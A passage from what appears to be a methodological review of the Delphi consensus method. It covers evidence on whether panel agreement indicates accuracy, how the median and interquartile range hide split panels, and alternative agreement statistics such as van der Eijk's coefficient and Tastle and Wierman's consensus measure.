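| Median improved after feedback | 36% | 35% |
| Median stayed the same | 39% | 54% |
| Median got worse | 25% | 11% |
| Average first-round spread | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Correlation between spread and error | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The higher correlation for forecasts is the best evidence in these experiments that a narrow range indicates accuracy, but it leaves about 60% of the variation in error unexplained. The forecasts also had a smaller spread than the factual answers but about the same average error, so a spread that indicates a good answer to one kind of question may not do so for another.

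Feedback then weakened the connection between spread and error. On 29 of the 32 forecasts, the ratio of error to spread rose between the rounds, typically by a factor of 1.8, so the same spread went with almost twice as much error in the second round as in the first. Researchers who want to judge accuracy from spread should use the answers panellists gave before feedback.

Dalkey and Brown also noticed a pattern they could not explain. They sorted the medians that had changed by whether the first one was too low or too high:

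| | First median too low: improved / got worse | First median too high: improved / got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in print | 78 / 32 | 10 / 28 |
| Forecasts | 31 / 10 | 14 / 4 |

On questions about published facts, medians that started too low mostly improved, while those that started too high mostly got worse. If few medians overshot the truth, about seven in ten in each group moved upwards. The medians improved overall because almost three times as many started too low as too high. A general drift towards larger numbers could therefore account for much of the gain that Dalkey had attributed to the pull of the truth. The forecasts show no such drift. About three-quarters of the changed medians improved, whether they started too low or too high. This is better evidence that the students drew on real knowledge, though the sample was only 59.

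In the 1968 experiments, students also rated their confidence or competence, usually from 1 to 5. Those who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the whole group, but a group's average self-rating helped to predict its error. For questions with an average self-rating of at least 3, the average error was 0.14 when the spread was below 0.5, so the median was typically off by about 15%. When the spread was 1.5 or more, the average error was 1.58, or almost a factor of five. At the same moderate spread, questions with self-ratings just below 3 had about twice the error of those with ratings of 3 or more. A narrow range is therefore a better sign of accuracy when the panellists also believe they know the subject.

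### A relevant fact against a position in the group

Dalkey wondered whether showing students the median did harm by giving them a target. A researcher could instead tell each student only the percentile of their answer, the percentage of the group that had given a lower one. The student would still have a reason to reconsider but no number to copy. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tried this with 20 general-knowledge questions in *The Delphi Method, IV* and found no improvement over showing the median and quartiles.

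They also tried adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles. This improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and the students changed more of their answers. Dalkey and Brown later published average errors for a series of 80 questions in which some groups received such a fact. In those groups the error fell from 1.28 to 0.81, so the typical median went from being wrong by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2. In the other groups the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.14, or from a factor of 3.3 to 3.1.

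Panellists who receive only statistics learn what the others think but little about the subject, so any improvement in their answers has to come mainly from knowledge they already had. If a real panel converges after a round in which nobody supplied new evidence, its agreement adds little to what the first-round answers showed.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman's 1974 report called the agreement of Delphi panels "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". In his view, real consensus comes from exchanging information and arguing until people understand the issue better. Delphi researchers instead show the panel a median that everyone knows will probably become the published result, and ask outliers to explain themselves. Outliers who refuse to change their answers may also face another tedious round of the same questions. Answers are no longer independent after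 the first round, so Sackman thought researchers should not present them as if many experts had separately reached the same view.

He compared this with Muzafer Sherif's experiments on a visual illusion, reported in 1936. A person in a completely dark room looks at a single fixed point of light, which seems to drift because there is nothing else to judge its position by. Sherif asked people to estimate how far it had moved, first alone and then in three sessions with one or two others who could hear their answers. By the last session their estimates had converged on a shared figure.

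The comparison is a fair warning, but it does not fit Dalkey's experiments well. Sherif's subjects had almost nothing to go on except one another, whereas Dalkey's students knew something about the questions, and their medians improved more often than they got worse. Sackman also cited Dalkey as showing that statistics alone produce as much consensus as statistics with reasons, but Dalkey's published results on that question are about accuracy, not consensus. The illusion seems closer to a vague rating question, where a panellist has no outside reference point and may take the group median for the right answer.

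Sackman also doubted that panellists thought hard enough to have a position worth defending. He timed himself as a member of a panel on home communication services and took 65 minutes to answer 207 questions, an average of 19 seconds each. Someone who answers that quickly has little reason to keep an answer when the panel's median differs from it. Sackman admitted that his experience might not be typical, and one person's time can't show how carefully the other panellists worked.

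In 1975, a journal devoted an entire issue to responses to Sackman's critique. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reports that Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based on misconception, but conceded that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed more research. Another respondent, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely, partly because RAND had published them.

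OBrien then reviewed the evidence on a related complaint, that expert and lay panels often give the same results. In one study, 26 experts and 25 housewives differed little in their answers about future communication services in the home. Welty repeated a study in which 58 senior scientists and science administrators had judged how technology would change American values. He used 192 engineering students, and later 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences either time. If laypeople reach the same answers, the experts' agreement can't owe much to their expertise. However, finding no significant difference between two small panels does not show that they are equivalent, and in one experiment OBrien reviewed, expert groups did write better health plans. He concluded that the method's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

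### Reasons against statistics

More experiments were available by 1999, when *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* compared Delphi panels with statistical groups, in which a researcher averages members' answers without giving them any feedback. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. There was no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured group methods.

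Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, give details that make these scores look less decisive in Delphi's favour. Only five of the twelve favourable studies found a significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave qualified support. In one, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In the two unfavourable studies, final answers were worse than first-round answers on seven of eight items in one and on three of four in the other.

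Most of these studies compared a panel's last round with its first, so they can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking again. Rowe and Wright cite two studies that included groups who answered repeatedly without feedback, and in both, feedback was superfluous or even harmful. That conflicts with Dalkey's small comparisons, in which the groups without feedback did not improve.

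Rowe and Wright thought the problem was the kind of feedback. In an experiment they published in 1996, one group answered again without feedback, another saw means and medians, and a third saw the panel's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The other two groups made larger changes that tended not to help. Rowe and Wright concluded that the wish to fit in influences people's answers more than information does, but that information leads to better changes.

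Best's 1974 experiment, which Rowe and Wright also cite, likewise found that medians with reasons produced more accurate judgments than medians alone. In Dalkey's 1968 experiment, however, reasons from students outside the IQR did not make a group any more accurate. The students were explaining guesses about almanac figures they didn't know, so their reasons probably contained little information. Dalkey suspected this too, and suggested that adding more opinions soon stops helping, while adding hard information might keep helping. Rowe and Wright recommend giving panellists the average and, tentatively, everyone's reasons, because people with similar forecasts may hold them for different reasons.

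### Trials with rated statements

More recent experiments have used rated statements, mainly in studies that develop core outcome sets, which are agreed minimum lists of the results that every clinical trial of a treatment should measure. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) had patients and health professionals rate items from 1 to 9 in two rounds. Two of the studies were about what to measure in trials of colorectal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction, and the third was about what surgeons should tell patients about surgery for oesophageal cancer. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either their own group's results only or the results of both groups, shown separately. Participants saw average scores in the colorectal and oesophageal studies,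 and in the breast reconstruction study they saw the percentage of people who had rated each item 7 to 9.

In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues used a similar design for prostate cancer and added a third format that showed participants the two groups' scores combined. The table shows how often patients and professionals agreed, after the second round, on whether to keep an item.

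| Study | Participants in round 2 | Saw own group only | Saw both groups separately | Saw both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 164 | 65% | 74% | not tested |
| Breast reconstruction | 259 | 82% | 94% | not tested |
| Oesophageal cancer | 252 | 65% | 78% | not tested |
| Prostate cancer | 158 | 92% | 90% | 87% |

In Brookes and colleagues' three studies, participants who saw both patients' and professionals' results agreed more, though the ratings themselves changed little. In the oesophageal study, for example, the gap between the two groups' average ratings was 0.23 points for participants who saw both groups' scores and 0.40 for those who saw only their own group's. These small shifts changed the verdicts because many items were close to the cut-off. In the prostate study the format made no meaningful difference, perhaps because patients and professionals already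 agreed on 84% to 91% of items in the first round.

The format of the feedback also influenced which items were kept. Among colorectal patients, 10 of 46 items passed in one feedback group but failed in the other. Some of this is chance, since each group had only about 40 patients. Brookes and colleagues noted that about a third of such mismatches across the studies came from differences of less than five percentage points.

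Some of the larger differences look like deference to professionals. In the first round, colorectal patients gave "passing blood" an average of 7, while professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only other patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. But patients did not always follow the professionals. They had rated the number of lymph nodes removed at 7 and professionals had rated it at 8, yet only 56% of the patients who saw the professionals' score went on to rate it essential, compared with 74% of those who had not seen it.

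None of these trials included a group that received no feedback, so they can't show how much feedback contributed to the convergence. MacLennan and colleagues asked participants why they had changed their scores. Of the 110 who answered, 51% mentioned having had time to reflect and 33% mentioned other people's scores. This suggests that a second questionnaire changes some scores even without feedback, although people may not notice or want to admit that they followed the group. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues, in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied three cancer surveys and found that many changes came from considering a question from other people's point of view, which feedback made easier. This is a kind of learning, though more about other people's priorities than about the facts.

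Brookes and colleagues also describe a randomised experiment by Meijering and Tobi in which all participants saw reasons and some also saw statistics. The statistics made no difference to how much people changed their answers, but those who saw only reasons agreed less with one another at the end. This fits Rowe and Wright's view that averages bring people into agreement more than arguments do. When people are rating statements, however, nobody can check whether the extra agreement was an improvement.

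A panel's spread can also fall when most members barely change their ratings. *Strategies to enhance risk communication about medicines in Malaysia* (2024) reports that the standard deviation fell for 21 of the 23 strategies that 39 panellists rated twice. The median change across a panellist's ratings was zero for 31 panellists and one point for the other eight, and a few small changes by panellists at the edges of the range were enough to narrow the spread.

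Dropout can have the same effect. Brookes and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that panellists with minority opinions are more likely to drop out, and between 11% and 26% of participants left each of their own studies after the first round. If those panellists leave, the IQR falls even if nobody changes a rating. MacLennan and colleagues found no sign of this, since the 13 people who left had given similar average scores to those who stayed. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the first-round IQR using only the people who also answered the last questionnaire.

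### From agreement to truth

On factual questions and forecasts, agreement is modest evidence of accuracy, and it is strongest before any feedback. When several people independently give similar answers, it may be because they all know something about the subject. After feedback, it may also be because they have all seen the same median. In RAND's figures, a narrow second-round range is a weaker sign of accuracy than an equally narrow first-round one.

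Where answers can be checked, researchers can also give more weight to experts who have been accurate in the past, instead of relying on agreement. The best-known method, by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, scores experts on questions whose answers the researcher already knows. Rowe and Wright still recommend equal weights for most Delphi forecasts, because good records of past accuracy are rare outside repetitive tasks such as weather forecasting, and self-rated expertise is an unreliable substitute.

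Neither weighting by past accuracy nor the evidence from RAND helps with most rated statements. Brookes and colleagues say that accuracy can't be assessed for a core outcome set because there is no correct result. Some ratings contain factual claims that later trials could test, such as the RAND/UCLA panel's judgments about the carotid operation. But no trial can show that patients were wrong to rate one outcome above another. Patients' agreement can justify using a shared list, provided they were free to disagree.

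Readers can judge the effect of showing a panel its median and range only if they know how closely the panel agreed beforehand. Sackman complained that most Delphi researchers did not publish the spread of first-round answers. If a report gives only the final IQR, an IQR of 1 could mean that the panel agreed from the start or that it moved closer together after seeing its median. Publishing the first-round median and IQR next to the final ones would show which happened.

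## Why the two numbers mislead when a panel is split

Some of RAND's early panels did not converge on one answer. In his 1967 paper, Helmer wrote that on a few questions opinions "began to polarize around two distinct values", as if two schools of thought had formed. Statisticians call such answers split, or bimodal, because they gather around two separate points with few in between. The median and IQR describe a panel well when most ratings lie near one point. When the ratings are split, the two numbers can hide a minority or suggest a compromise that nobody supports.

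### How two camps change the median and IQR

Suppose that everyone on a large panel rates a statement either 2 or 8, and let p be the share who choose 8. In the ordered list of ratings, all the 2s come before the 8s, so the upper quartile becomes 8 when p passes one quarter, the median when p passes one half, and the lower quartile when p passes three quarters.

| Share rating the statement 8 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | IQR |
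|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 25% to 50% | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Above 75% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The same pattern holds for a split between any two points on any scale. The IQR is 0 if the smaller camp has less than a quarter of the panel, and equals the gap between the camps if it has more. A panel split 80 to 20 has the same IQR as a unanimous one, and a panel split 70 to 30 has the same IQR as one split evenly. The median gives the majority's rating but not the size of the majority, so it is 8 whether 51% of the panel chose 8 or everyone did.

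In a small panel, one or two people can determine whether the IQR reveals a split. If two of twelve experts choose 8 and the others choose 2, the IQR is 0. If four choose 8, it is 6. If three choose 8, it is 1.5 by the inclusive formula and 4.5 by the exclusive one, so how clearly the IQR reflects disagreement by a quarter of the panel can depend on the software used.

At least one study nevertheless treated a high median as enough for consensus. In *Disease burden and unmet medical need in severe hemophilia in Greece*, six clinicians and fifteen patients formed separate panels and rated statements from 1 to 5. A panel reached consensus if at least 70% of its members gave a 4 or 5, or if the median was at least 4. The 70% condition adds nothing, because any statement that meets it also has a median of at least 4. If eight patients had rated a statement 4 and the other seven had rated it 1,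 the median would be 4 and the statement would pass with 53% in favour.

The procedure Helmer described, in which only panellists outside the interquartile range had to give reasons, also works badly when a panel splits into two camps. When each camp has more than a quarter of the panel, the quartiles fall at the two camps' positions. Nobody is outside the range, so nobody has to explain anything, although this is when the researcher most needs reasons. When one camp has less than a quarter, all its members are outside the range and must justify themselves to a majority that need not give its own reasons.

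### Hidden opponents and a median nobody chose

An IQR of 0 can hide a minority's ratings, as in Statement C, which two of the twelve hypothetical experts rated 1. Researchers often read an IQR of 0 as complete agreement. Vandelanotte and colleagues called it the highest level of consensus their method could achieve. *Delphi panel consensus on genetic testing for prostate cancer in Australia* states that it "signifies a perfect consensus among panel members", although the paper had just noted that the IQR is not sensitive to outliers.

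With the inclusive formula, an IQR of 0 in a panel of twelve guarantees only that the third to tenth ratings, in ascending order, are identical. The two lowest and two highest can differ from them by any amount. For example, two 1s, eight 5s and two 9s give an IQR of 0. In a very large panel, almost half of the members could differ from the rest, as long as fewer than a quarter gave lower ratings and fewer than a quarter gave higher ones.

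Percentage agreement does not reveal the two experts who opposed statement C either, because the other ten (83%) are enough to meet a 75% consensus threshold.

For statement B, the misleading number is the median of 5, a rating no expert gave. On a scale of agreement, 5 usually means "neither agree nor disagree", so a reader would think the experts were undecided, although half rejected the statement and half supported it. If the researcher sends this median back to the panel, both camps will see a position no one took presented as the group's view.

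The mean has the same problem. *Depression in the Elderly. Consensus Statement of the Spanish Psychogeriatric Association* calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean rating of each item on a 9-point scale. If the interval included 5, the researchers planned to describe the cause, because the panellists might hold markedly different opinions or most might have no firm view. For statement B, the interval would run from about 3.2 to 6.9, so the researchers would have to look for the cause, which they could find only in the ratings and comments.

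Another way to distinguish indecision from opposition is to measure them separately. In *Agreeing the content of a patient‐reported outcome measure for primary care*, panellists answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" on whether each possible outcome met three criteria. The researchers treated a low share of "yes" answers as doubt and a substantial minority of "no" answers as opposition. A panel that answered only "maybe" would show doubt but no opposition. Outcomes that polarised the panel went on to the next round.

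Statements B and D show a third error. They have the same mean (5.08), median and IQR, but the experts are in two camps on B and scattered across the scale on D. The researcher should therefore follow them up differently. On B, the researcher can ask each camp for its reasons and find out who belongs to it. D has no camps to compare, and the experts may have understood the statement in many different ways.

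A split panel can count as having reached consensus if the IQR cut-off is high enough. If half a panel rates a feature 2 and the other half rates it 4, the IQR is 2, which Vandelanotte and colleagues accepted as moderate consensus.

### Groups with different outlooks

Panels often split by profession, or between the people who provide a service and those who use it. In *Development and consensus-based validation of a comprehensive population survey instrument* (Baron, Batsios and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts rated the relevance of possible questions, from 1 to 5, for a survey of how ready residents of German towns are for crises. The panel split on two questions, one about accepting temporary restrictions on movement ordered by the state and the other about deploying the armed forces without an explicit civilian request. Military and government panellists gave both a median of 4 to 5, while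 church and lay panellists gave them a median of 2 to 3.

The final IQR for each question was 1.30, not far above the common limit of 1. This figure is puzzling, since both common formulas give multiples of a quarter when 24 people choose whole numbers. Baron and colleagues found the two camps only because they compared the groups' medians. Church and civil-society representatives had three of the 26 seats, too few to widen the IQR much by themselves.

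The researchers had decided beforehand to keep an item despite lasting disagreement if its overall median was at least 3.5 and at least 75% of one group supported it. Both questions met these conditions, so they stayed in the questionnaire with a note about the disagreement. This rule favours the larger camp, because agreement within that camp can be enough to keep an item. That does little harm in a survey, where asking residents about movement restrictions does not endorse them. In a treatment guideline, the same rule could turn one profession's preference into a recommendation.

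The panel behind *Strategies to enhance risk communication about medicines in Malaysia* disagreed about offering incentives to drug companies that maintain good systems for communicating risks. A third of the panellists rated this strategy 1 or 2 and a third rated it 4 or 5. The remaining third must have chosen 3, so the median was 3, or "medium priority". The researchers defined disagreement as at least 30% of ratings at each end, and reported that only this strategy met the definition. The strategy fell far short of the 75% support needed for the final list.

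Healthcare professionals who receive the warnings rated the incentives higher than the specialists who send the warnings did, and Malaysian panellists rated the incentives higher than foreign ones did. These two comparisons overlap because all the recipients worked in Malaysia. If the researchers ran both comparisons on all 34 strategies in the second round, about three would have been statistically significant by chance. It is plausible that these groups differed, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the panel disagreed.

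Expertise can divide a panel too. Jillson, in Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook, described a panel on American drug-abuse policy that voted on whether patients should have to stay in treatment for a minimum time. Of the panellists who rated themselves experts on policy, 70% supported the requirement, while 77% of the others opposed it. The overall result of such a vote depends mainly on how many people the researcher invited from each group.

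In the same handbook, Jones reported a study that avoided this problem by using a separate Delphi panel for each group. Sixty-one senior staff from four US Air Force organisations, one that planned future systems and three research laboratories, ranked 30 proposed systems in three rounds. On importance to national defence, the planners converged less than the laboratory staff, although Jones thought the planners were the best qualified to judge it. He warned that a joint panel might have created a "false sense of expert agreement", because the laboratories' closer agreement would have concealed the planners' doubts.

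Jones also checked whether self-interest explained the differences by comparing how the groups ranked the systems that depended on each laboratory's own research. One laboratory ranked its own systems lower than any other group did, another was in the middle, and the third ranked its own highest, but only by a small margin. He concluded that there was no real bias. The planners gave more weight to distant, advanced systems, and he suggested that they knew more about the possible benefits while the laboratory staff knew more about the technical difficulties.

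### Evidence, wording and conditions

Jones's explanation resembles Helmer's earlier one for polarised panels, that the two schools were using different data or interpreting the same data differently. Helmer thought several more rounds of anonymous debate might find and remove the cause. Even if they did not, he argued, they would clarify the issue by setting out the reasoning behind each position. That benefit depends on collecting reasons, so a panel that exchanges only medians and ranges does not get it.

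Some splits come from a statement that panellists read in two ways. Baron and colleagues' study offers some evidence of how common this is. In its first round, seven questions had an IQR above 1.6. After the researchers reworded them, five had an IQR of 1.4 or less, and only the two about state and military powers remained in dispute. Rewording may not explain all of the change, because the panellists also saw the group's results between rounds.

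In *Position Statement on the Diagnosis, Treatment, and Response Evaluation to Systemic Therapies*, which concerns advanced neuroendocrine tumours, a steering committee examined every statement that failed to reach consensus in the first round. It rewrote statements if it thought the wording was ambiguous, and sent them back unchanged if it thought the issue itself was controversial. The committee couldn't make this sensible distinction from the median and IQR, so it had to rely on the panellists' reasons and its own judgement.

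A panel can also split when every expert would agree with a statement only under certain conditions. Suppose a panel rates the statement "Patients with this condition should have surgery". Half the experts think of young, healthy patients and answer 8, and the other half think of frail patients and answer 2. They might all agree that surgery suits the first group and not the second, but they can't express this in a single rating. The remedy, which the RAND/UCLA panels used, is to divide the statement and rate each part.

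Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tried to record such conditions. Their panels of six senior experts, assisted by an AI model, rated statements about physical training and gave a written reason for every rating. When the ratings varied but the reasons pointed to the same conditions, the researchers classified the result as "conditional consensus". Of 159 statements on strength and mixed training, 94 reached conditional consensus and 60 reached strong consensus. For instance, the experts supported training to the point of failure depending on the type of exercise, the person's ability to recover and the phase of training.

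The study suggests that conditions account for much of the variation in ratings on practical advice. However, a single facilitator decided which reasons were compatible, and could reclassify a divergent statement as conditional after asking for clarification. The three categories of consensus cover all 159 statements, yet the paper also mentions a few that did not reach consensus. A category that allows almost any spread of ratings can hide some splits in the panel, even if it explains others.

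### How a split disappears between rounds

Repeated feedback can make a split panel look as if it agrees while some of the smaller camp still disagree. Suppose five of twelve experts rate a statement 2 and seven rate it 8, so the IQR is 6. If two members of the smaller camp change to 8, the IQR falls to 1.5 by the inclusive formula, and the statement passes the rule used by Shawahna. If three change to 8, or leave the panel instead, the IQR is 0.

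In another chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe an experiment on how the group's average influences ratings. They asked 21 members of a transport-planning class to rate nine goals for a hypothetical road or rail link. After the first round, they gave the participants a false distribution of the ratings for one goal, keeping costs low. Several participants moved towards the false average. They mostly moved back after seeing the next results, but the ratings stayed slightly lower than at the start. The panel was small and the researchers falsified the ratings for only one goal, but the experiment shows that people can move their ratings towards a group average even when it is wrong.

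Participants who conformed most closely to the most popular rating were also less satisfied with the process. Scheibe and colleagues could not tell which caused which, but they warned that anonymity might have encouraged people "to capitulate, but only on paper", and that they might later return to their original views. If so, a narrow final IQR reflects panellists giving in rather than agreeing, and an organisation that acts on it may face the same opposition again.

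Panelists with rigid opinions may not keep a split visible. Mulgrave and Ducanis, also writing in the 1975 handbook, tested 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, for dogmatism and expected the more dogmatic ones to hold to their answers. Over three rounds, the most dogmatic students instead changed their answers significantly more often than the least dogmatic. The researchers suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority and that these students, finding no other, accepted the group's median.

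Dropout can also hide a split. According to Linstone and Turoff, one common reason Delphi studies fail is that researchers ignore disagreements, so discouraged dissenters leave and an "artificial consensus" results. People leave for other reasons too, but the effect can be the same if one side loses more members than the other. *Core outcomes in neonatology* reports a survey on what research on newborn babies should measure. In the first round, the average scores of parents and patients correlated at 0.83 with those of nurses and therapists but only at 0.51 with those of doctors. The doctors' scores correlated at 0.96 with those of researchers.

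| Group | Completed round 1 | Completed round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and patients | 111 | 53 |
| Nurses and allied professionals | 44 | 33 |
| Doctors | 74 | 59 |
| Researchers | 31 | 28 |

Doctors and researchers made up 40% of those who completed the first round and 50% of those who completed the last. In a panel with two opposing camps, such a shift could move the median from one camp to the other without anyone changing their mind. The neonatal study did not rely on one overall figure and also listed the highest-scoring outcomes for each group.

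Researchers can plan for a split panel. Under the protocol *Core Health Outcomes In Childhood Epilepsy (CHOICE)*, every participant sees separate results for families and professionals, so a difference between the groups stays visible between rounds. Stopping when the ratings are stable also preserves a split. Scheibe and colleagues proposed measuring stability by counting how many people would have had to change their rating to turn one round's distribution into the next. On one goal, this was six of the 21 participants (29%) after the second round and two (10%) after the third. They treated anything below 15% as stable because some ratings always fluctuate.

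### In defence of the median and IQR

Much of this criticism concerns how researchers interpret the numbers. A large split does show up in the IQR. Whenever the smaller camp has more than a quarter of the panel, the IQR is at least as wide as the space between the camps. For statement B it is 6, far above any of the published cut-offs, so no researcher who applied them would report consensus. They would still have to look at the ratings to see whether the panel was split or scattered.

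The method's early users did not intend the summary to replace the ratings. Dalkey proposed checking that the ratings did not cluster at both ends of the scale, and Scheibe and colleagues gave their participants a chart of all the ratings with the mean. According to the Swiss portal naturalsciences.ch, researchers usually present the results of a Delphi study as averages, along with the distribution of the ratings and the arguments for and against. This defence of summary statistics works only if researchers actually publish the distribution.

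A consensus rule can also reasonably allow a small minority to be outvoted. In *What should selective cardiometabolic prevention programmes in European primary care look like?*, a statement counted as appropriate only if its median was 7 to 9 and nobody rated it 1 to 3, so any one expert could block it. Such a rule becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each expert independently has a 5% chance of giving a low rating through a misreading or a personal quirk, the chance of at least one such rating is 46% in a panel of 12 and 87% in a panel of 40.

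Other researchers set the limit higher. The protocol *Establishing a core outcome set for treatment of uncomplicated appendicitis in children* requires more than 70% of each stakeholder group to rate an outcome 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% to rate it 1 to 3. *Development and validation of a Delphi consensus-based questionnaire for the multidisciplinary management* uses a RAND/UCLA rule, under which a high median counts as disagreement only if at least a third of the panel gives low ratings. Statement C, with 17% of its ratings at the bottom, would fail the first two of these three rules and pass the last.

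The choice between a 15% limit and a one-third limit on low ratings depends on what a low rating means. If two of twelve experts consider a survey question irrelevant, overruling them does little harm. If they rate a treatment 1 because they have seen it injure patients, their reasons matter more than their number, and researchers need to ask for those reasons whichever limit they use.

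## Measures that show the shape of opinion

The median and IQR depend on only a few positions in the ordered list of ratings, so they can be the same for a panel split into two camps (statement B) and one with scattered ratings (statement D). Other measures use every rating.

### The histogram

A histogram shows how many panellists chose each point on the scale. The table gives these counts for the four statements that twelve hypothetical experts rated from 1 to 9.

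| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The counts leave out only who gave which rating. They show that nobody rated B between 4 and 6, that the ratings for D cover almost the whole scale, and that two experts rejected C while ten strongly supported it.

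The researcher still has to decide what counts as a peak, sometimes for more than a hundred statements. In 1969 the sociologist Johan Galtung proposed sorting distributions into types, such as A for one peak in the middle and U for a peak at each end. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) describes software that sorts distributions this way automatically. The result can depend on the tolerance the user sets, which is the largest difference between neighbouring counts that the program ignores. For counts of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1, a tolerance of 0.5 gives a single peak, but a tolerance of 1 gives a flat distribution. The types are also broad. B, C and D all belong to type S, which covers most distributions with several peaks.

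Researchers who want a number can choose among several statistics. The table gives four of them for the same ratings, one in two versions.

| Statement | Van der Eijk's agreement | Consensus | Bimodality coefficient (population formula) | Bimodality coefficient (sample formula) | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| B | −0.03 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
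| D | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

### Van der Eijk's agreement coefficient

In 2001 the political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a coefficient for ordered scales. It is 1 when everyone chooses the same point, 0 when the ratings are spread evenly over all the points, and −1 when half the panel is at each end.

To calculate the coefficient of agreement, the researcher cuts the histogram of ratings into horizontal layers. The bottom layer contains the same number of ratings from every scale point that anyone chose, and that number equals the count at the least popular of those points. The researcher repeats this with the remaining ratings until none are left. The coefficient is the average agreement of the layers, weighted by the number of ratings in each.

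For a layer that uses S of the K points on the scale, Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, gives this formula:

agreement = U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

The part in brackets is 1 if the layer uses a single point and 0 if it uses all of them. U reduces the result when there are gaps. To find U, take every set of three points of which the layer uses exactly two. TDU is the number of sets in which the unused point lies between the two used ones, and TU is the number in which it lies to one side. Then

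U = ((K − 2) × TU − (K − 1) × TDU) / ((K − 2) × (TU + TDU))

If the layer has no gaps, U is 1. Statement B has four layers:

| Layer | Ratings in the layer | Number of experts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 8 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 4 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

In layer 3, the unused points 3 to 7 lie between the used points, so TDU is 5. The unused points 1 and 9 lie outside them, so TU is 2. U is therefore −26/49, or −0.53, and the layer's agreement is −0.53 × 7/8 = −0.46.

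The weighted average for B is −0.03, close to the 0.08 for the scattered statement D. This is because the two camps in B are near the ends of the scale but not at them, and the single expert in layer 4 counts as perfect agreement. Without that expert, the coefficient would be −0.13. For a panel split evenly between 3 and 7, the coefficient would be 0.07, so a moderate split can look like no pattern.

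The coefficient uses only the order of the points, so the steps between them need not be equal. However, the software must be given every point on the scale, including those nobody chose. If a researcher entered only the counts 2, 8 and 2 for statement C, the program would treat ratings of 1, 8 and 9 as neighbours. C would then score 0.50 and A, entered in the same way, 0.44. The programs by Ruedin and Ecker both let users declare the unused points.

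### Tastle and Wierman's consensus measure

William Tastle and Mark Wierman based their measure on Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of outcomes is. Entropy ignores the order of the categories, so they added each rating's distance from the mean:

Cns = 1 + Σ p × log₂(1 − |x − mean| / width)

The sum runs over the points x on the scale, p is the share of the panel choosing each point, and the width is 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. The result is 1 for a unanimous panel and 0 for a panel split evenly between the two ends.

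For statement C the mean is 7. The two experts who answered 1 are 6 points away, so the logarithm for each is log₂(0.25) = −2. Their answers together subtract 2/12 × 2 = 0.33 from the score. The other ten answers subtract only 0.20, which leaves a score of 0.47. The minority therefore lowers the score, although the IQR is 0.

The measure may give the minority too much weight. A panel spread evenly over the nine points scores 0.49, so C looks slightly worse than no agreement, although ten of its twelve experts chose 8 or 9. B (0.39) and D (0.43) also score almost the same. A panel split evenly between 3 and 7 would score 0.58, better than the evenly spread panel.

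Scores from scales of different lengths are not quite comparable. The documentation of Stan, a statistical modelling platform, gives 0.5 as the consensus value for an even spread, but on a 5-point scale the formula gives 0.43. Because the formula uses the mean, it also treats the steps between points as equal.

Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, propose a variant of the measure that uses distance from "strongly agree" instead of from the mean. Their example shows that different sets of answers can get the same score. In two invented groups of 16 answers, the counts from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" are 0, 7, 3, 4, 2 and 2, 6, 2, 2, 4. Both groups score 54%, although the second has twice as many strong disagreements. Tastle and Tastle conclude that neither group is better than the other, but a teacher would probably want to know about the second group's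 four strong disagreements.

### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient was designed to detect two peaks:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

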